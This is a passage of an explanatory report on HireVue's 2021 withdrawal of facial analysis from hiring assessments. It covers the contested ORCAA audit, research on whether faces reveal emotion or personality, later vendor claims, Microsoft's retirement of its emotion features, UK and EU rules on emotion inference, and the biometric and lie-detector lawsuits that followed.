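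The Markup reported that ORCAA had not examined the algorithms' code or training data. Zuloaga replied that HireVue had not limited the auditors' access and that ORCAA had chosen to focus on how the algorithm affected people. Liz O'Sullivan, a co-founder of the AI monitoring company Arthur, praised ORCAA's analysis but said HireVue was undermining the whole auditing field by using the analysis as marketing. In Fast Company, Engler accused HireVue of caring more about good press than genuine self-examination, according to VentureBeat. Parker denied that the company had mischaracterised the audit and said he was proud of the outcome. O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment, but ORCAA's chief strategist, Jacob Appel, told VentureBeat that the lack of legal standards for audits had contributed to such disputes.

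## Did the decision change what companies claim about reading emotion from faces?

HireVue changed its claims about its own product, but it did not concede that reading emotion or character from a face is unsound. Zuloaga wrote in the announcement that visual analysis had "far less correlation to job performance" than the rest of the assessment in most jobs. That statement is about usefulness, and it allows for exceptions such as customer-facing jobs. Zuloaga added that HireVue would keep researching this area and that its methods might change as technology developed.

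Lisa Feldman Barrett, a Northeastern University psychologist who studies emotion, told Wired that a face does not by itself reveal emotion or character, and that deciding people's outcomes from facial data alone is a bad idea. If she is right, HireVue should not have scored faces even when its language software was poor.

### Detecting a movement and knowing what it means

Barrett, Ralph Adolphs and colleagues had set out the evidence in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review of more than 1,000 papers. They distinguished detecting a facial movement from knowing what it means, which vendors often confuse. They asked how reliably people make the expected face when they feel an emotion, whether that face is specific to the emotion, and whether the pattern holds across cultures and situations. In the studies they reviewed, angry people scowled only about 30% of the time. That is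 more often than chance would predict, but looking for scowls would still miss most anger, and people also scowl when they are concentrating or confused.

A hypothetical example shows how much specificity matters. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidates are angry and 30% of those 50 scowl, which makes 15 people. If 10% of the other 950 also scowl, that adds 95. A program that detects scowls perfectly and labels each one as anger will be wrong about 95 of the 110 people it flags. A better camera would not help, because the error comes from inferring anger from a scowl.

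Facial action units don't close this gap. The coding system behind them describes only facial movements and contains no emotion labels, according to *The Facial Action Coding System for Characterization of Human Affective Response*, a review of 55 studies of how people react to consumer products. Researchers in those studies were inconsistent in how they inferred emotions from movements. Some emotions may also have no distinctive facial expression. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* accepts that fear, anger and joy have facial expressions, but lists jealousy, envy and regret among the emotions that apparently do not.

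Research on actors also supports Barrett's position. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, researchers coded photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. The actors portrayed only three of 13 emotion categories (fear, happiness and surprise) with even moderate reliability and specificity. People also judged the photographs differently when they read the scenarios. However, the photographs were posed still images, and a job interview produces spontaneous movement.

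The best reply from within emotion research is that still photographs and a handful of labels are the wrong test. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes a theory in which a person's appraisals, meaning their quick evaluations of what is happening, directly produce parts of an expression. A raised brow might reflect surprise at something new without the whole face matching a template. Observers would work out the appraisals first and then the emotion. Facial movements carry more meaning in this theory than in Barrett's account, but the theory would not justify a simple hiring tool, because a camera records a candidate's brow and not what the candidate was reacting to, which could be the question, a noise in the next room or their own image on the screen.

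Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, describe scientists' conclusions as "still debated" and want research on how the whole body moves in context. Neither side of the debate offers much support for judging strangers from their faces alone.

### Predicting careers from photographs

Defenders of facial measurement also argue that a prediction can be accurate even if nobody knows what a facial expression means. HireVue's custom models could in principle predict sales figures directly from muscle movements. Barrett's review does not rule that out, but it gives a reason to doubt that a pattern found in one workplace would hold in another.

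The most striking recent evidence for prediction comes from Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025). *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* tested whether personality traits estimated from the LinkedIn pictures of about 96,000 MBA graduates predicted the rank of their business schools and their later careers. The software estimated the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Its developers had trained it on photographs of volunteers who had also filled in a personality questionnaire.

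The traits were modestly associated with pay. The researchers ranked graduates by the mix of traits that went with higher pay. After controlling for race, age, attractiveness, school and features of the photograph, they found that men in the top fifth earned 4.3% more in their first job after the degree than men in the bottom fifth, and women 4.7% more. For men, this difference was larger than the gap between Black and White graduates. The researchers acknowledge that the vast majority of the variation in careers remained unexplained.

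These results support scoring job applicants less strongly than they may seem to. The pay figures are estimates that a data company, Revelio Labs, derived from details such as job title, employer and location, and the study did not measure how well anyone did their job. The software's personality estimates also correlate only weakly with questionnaire answers. In the developers' own validation sample, the correlations were between 0.14 and 0.36, so the estimates accounted for 2% to 13% of the variation. When Guenzel and colleagues compared the estimates with surveys of students at leading business schools, the average correlation was 0.17 for men and 0.19 for women, or about 3% of the variation.

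The study also can't separate the effects of a person's character from the effects of other people's reactions to their face. Guenzel and colleagues list such reactions as one possible link between faces and personality, and leave the mechanism to other researchers. If employers favour people who look conscientious, a photograph will predict careers even if those people are no more conscientious than anyone else. A hiring tool built on that pattern would repeat the employers' preference and appear to confirm it.

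The study also does not vindicate HireVue's old feature. The researchers found that the software gave stable results whether a person was smiling or had a neutral expression, so it was responding mostly to the fixed features of a face, whereas HireVue measured movement. Zuloaga said in SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* that the company had never evaluated candidates on "sensitive or personal" visual attributes.

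Guenzel and colleagues do not advocate using their method in hiring. They call it statistical discrimination "in its most fundamental form", because people can hardly change the features it relies on. They were less cautious in the abstract of March 2025, where they described the measure as "suitable for wide adoption in academic research and hiring processes", with a warning about ethics. In the 2026 abstract they kept the warning but no longer recommended the measure for hiring.

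Critics see this research as a revival of physiognomy, the discredited practice of judging character from facial features. Birhane and Andrews (2024) argue in *The reanimation of pseudoscience and its ethical repercussions* that the ethical harms and the bad science often have the same causes. The University of Cambridge's *Claims AI can boost workplace diversity are spurious and dangerous, researchers argue* describes a demonstration tool called the Personality Machine, in which a change of expression, clothing or lighting could produce a radically different personality reading. Guenzel and colleagues, by contrast, report stable results, but they used different software, so neither finding refutes the other.

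Some developers now say that their models don't measure a person's actual personality. *Knowing You at First Glance* (2026) presents a model that infers personality from faces, and describes the predicted traits as "perceived impressions rather than intrinsic personality". The paper advises against using the model for high-stakes decisions. This goes further than HireVue did in 2021, because it qualifies what the scores mean as well as how useful they are.

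### HireVue's claims since 2021

In 2019, according to Guenzel and colleagues, HireVue advertised its video assessments as giving "excellent insight" into social intelligence and personality traits. The company continued to make similar claims after it dropped facial analysis. Wired reported in January 2021 that the software still produced measures of "dependability" and "emotional intelligence".

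HireVue's claims are now more restrained. In *Better hiring science means better hiring results*, the company says it scores "job-relevant skills, behaviors, and competencies" chosen for each role. It says its AI-scored video assessments analyse the transcript, not facial expressions, body language, appearance, background or tone of voice. This matches its categorical statement of March 2022, and no direct public evidence of how the current software works contradicts it.

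HireVue tells customers on an undated page of an older help site that the algorithm analyses around 25,000 data points and that nonverbal communication is key, "including voice tone, facial expressions, eye movements, and speech rates". The page is probably outdated, because it describes comparing candidates with top performers in the same position, as the older custom models did, and it conflicts with everything the company has published since 2022. It is poor evidence that HireVue still scores faces, but an applicant who found it could reasonably think so.

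The transcript-only claim is harder to apply to HireVue's newer products. In June 2026, HireVue (2026) launched AI Interviewer, which it calls a "voice-based solution". The product may not score the speaker's voice, since HireVue says that AI-scored responses depend on the content of an answer, but the company's explicit promise to ignore tone of voice refers to video assessments. HireVue also uses fraud detection to look for "potentially suspicious activity", but doesn't specify whether any of the signals come from the video. Checking for cheating is a different purpose from scoring a candidate, though either might lead to a rejection.

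### Whether other vendors followed

By February 2021, HireVue's decision had not become the industry standard that Zuloaga hoped for. That month, the German public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk published *Objective or Biased*, a test of software from the Munich start-up Retorio. The software estimated personality from video, including facial expressions. The reporters found that the scores changed when the same person put on glasses or a headscarf, or sat in front of a bookshelf.

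The evidence on later years is thinner. Guenzel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that various firms used AI to evaluate personality and that their algorithms were largely secret. One of their examples is a page from the recruitment software company Elevatus about gauging personality through video interviews, but the page doesn't show that Elevatus scored faces. In the 2026 abstract, Guenzel and colleagues refer to the "growing use" of personality extraction from photographs in industry screening, which would be unlikely if the industry had followed HireVue's lead. But the abstract gives no figures for how many vendors kept, dropped or added facial scoring.

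Secrecy is a large part of the problem. A vendor can stop advertising emotion scores but still use facial data in its models, or it can claim insight into personality while analyzing only words. HireVue announced its change about ten months after making it.

### Microsoft and the regulators

Some later decisions did address the scientific objection. In June 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire the features of its Face service that were meant to infer emotional states, along with others that estimated attributes such as age and gender. New customers lost access immediately, and existing ones had until 30 June 2023. Sarah Bird wrote in Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* (2022) that there was no scientific consensus on the definition of emotions, and that inferences might not generalise across regions and groups of people. HireVue had not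 acknowledged either problem. Microsoft kept an exception for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to blind people.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, warned organisations in October 2022 against relying on immature emotion analysis technologies. Deputy commissioner Stephen Bonner said of such technologies, "They may not work yet, or indeed ever." The regulator had not yet seen an emotion analysis technology that met data protection requirements. The warning concerned how the regulator would apply existing law and did not create a new prohibition.

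The European Union went further by prohibiting the sale or use of AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for systems intended for medical or safety reasons. The ban, in Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, has applied since 2 February 2025. In its *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the European Commission treats recruitment as part of the workplace, so the ban protects job applicants as well as employees. The Commission also limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as the face or voice. The ban therefore doesn't cover software that infers emotion from written text, and it probably doesn't cover HireVue's scoring of transcripts.

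The ban may not cover everything HireVue's old feature did. The Act distinguishes emotions from obvious expressions such as a smile, so software may detect a smile as long as it does not infer happiness from it. A vendor could argue that a model linking smiles directly to sales never infers an emotion. The article also refers to emotions but not to personality, so it may not cover tools that estimate conscientiousness from a photograph.

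Such tools would still face the Act's rules for high-risk systems, a category that includes recruitment software. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these rules to December 2027 for recruitment software and to August 2028 for some other high-risk systems. The amendments do not appear to have changed the ban on emotion inference.

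Microsoft, the UK regulator and EU legislators all acted after HireVue did, but that alone is not evidence that HireVue influenced them. Neither Microsoft nor the regulator mentioned HireVue in its announcement, and the AI Act names no company. The influence of emotion research is easier to trace. In the Act's recitals, EU legislators criticise emotion inference for limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues had identified the same shortcomings in almost the same words.

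### The Illinois biometric suit

HireVue's earlier practice also led to lawsuits. Kristen Deyerler applied for a job with Varsity Tutors through HireVue's platform in September 2019, before HireVue stopped building facial inputs into new models, according to *Video Screening Co. HireVue Illegally Collected Illinois Job Applicants' Facial Scans*. She sued in an Illinois state court in January 2022, and the case later moved to federal court. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act lets people recover $1,000 per violation, or $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless. With thousands of applicants, the total damages could be very large.

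By 2024, six plaintiffs were alleging that HireVue had collected their facial geometry without proper consent, published no policy on how long it kept the data, shared the data with storage companies and profited from it. On 26 February 2024, the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois dismissed only the claim about profit. The judge reasoned that selling software is not the same as selling the biometric data of the people it analyses.

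HireVue argued unsuccessfully that Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, as the more specific law, displaced the state's biometric privacy law for video interviews. That would have helped the company considerably, because the interview law contained no provision for damages. The judge saw no conflict between the two laws and held that a company could have to obey both. Epstein Becker Green's *Deyerler v. HireVue Expands Biometric Privacy Law to AI Video Interview Platform* (2024) also stresses this point in its advice to employers.

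HireVue denied collecting or storing biometric data, and the ruling did not decide whether it had. The company also submitted a declaration that only one of the six plaintiffs, Max Ellithorpe, had taken an interview that used its assessment software. Three plaintiffs remained when the two sides jointly filed to dismiss the case on 20 January 2026, Bloomberg Law reported. The two sides may have settled privately, or the plaintiffs may have decided not to continue.

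### Lie-detector suits in Massachusetts

Brendan Baker sued an employer, the pharmacy chain CVS, under a lie detector law rather than a biometric privacy law. Massachusetts prohibits employers from giving applicants a lie detector test, which the law defines broadly enough to include any device used to assess a person's honesty. Job applications must also include a notice of this prohibition. Baker applied to CVS around January 2021 and recorded a HireVue interview. In the amended complaint, *Baker v. CVS Health Corporation* (2023), he alleged that the interview was an illegal lie detector test and that CVS had left out the notice.

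The complaint relies heavily on marketing. It quotes a HireVue blog post claiming that video interviewing could "scale your lie detection" and "screen out embellishers", and it lists interview questions such as "What does integrity mean to you?" It also alleges that HireVue sent recordings to Affectiva, an emotion-recognition company, whose software tracked anger, joy, contempt and smirks. If so, HireVue was using emotion labels, not only muscle movements. But the complaint supports this with a slide deck from 2016, more than four years before Baker's interview. Elsewhere it quotes a description of HireVue's inputs as having included facial expressions "up until recently". HireVue may have assessed Baker with an older model that still used facial expressions, but the complaint does not establish this.

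CVS asked the court to dismiss only the claim about the missing notice, which left the main allegation untested. Judge Saris refused on 16 February 2024, reasoning that the notice would have prompted Baker to view the interview more critically (*Baker v. CVS Health Corporation*, FindLaw). Legal Dive (2024) reported a tentative settlement on 17 July 2024, with no details of any payment or changes to CVS's practices. Within two months, Baker's lawyers had filed two more class actions against retailers over the notice requirement, according to Jones Day's *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024).

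JPMorgan Chase fared better in a later case. Mozart Saint Cyr, who applied to the bank in 2023 and 2024, alleged that HireVue's software had analysed his language, tone and facial cues, although HireVue had stated in 2022 that it used neither visual nor audio data. On 22 October 2025, Judge Brian Murphy dismissed the lie-detector claim without deciding what the software had measured. Fisher Phillips' *When Is AI Use in Massachusetts Illegal* explains that Saint Cyr had to show that JPMorgan used the HireVue interview to assess honesty, not just that the interview could do so. The judge sent the claim about the missing notice to state court.

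A tool's purpose matters under this law, so how vendors advertise it matters too. Fisher Phillips, which represents employers, advises them to avoid vendors that promote "deception detection" or "honesty scoring" and to ask their existing vendors to remove such language. That gives vendors a commercial reason to claim less in Massachusetts, even if their software stays the same.
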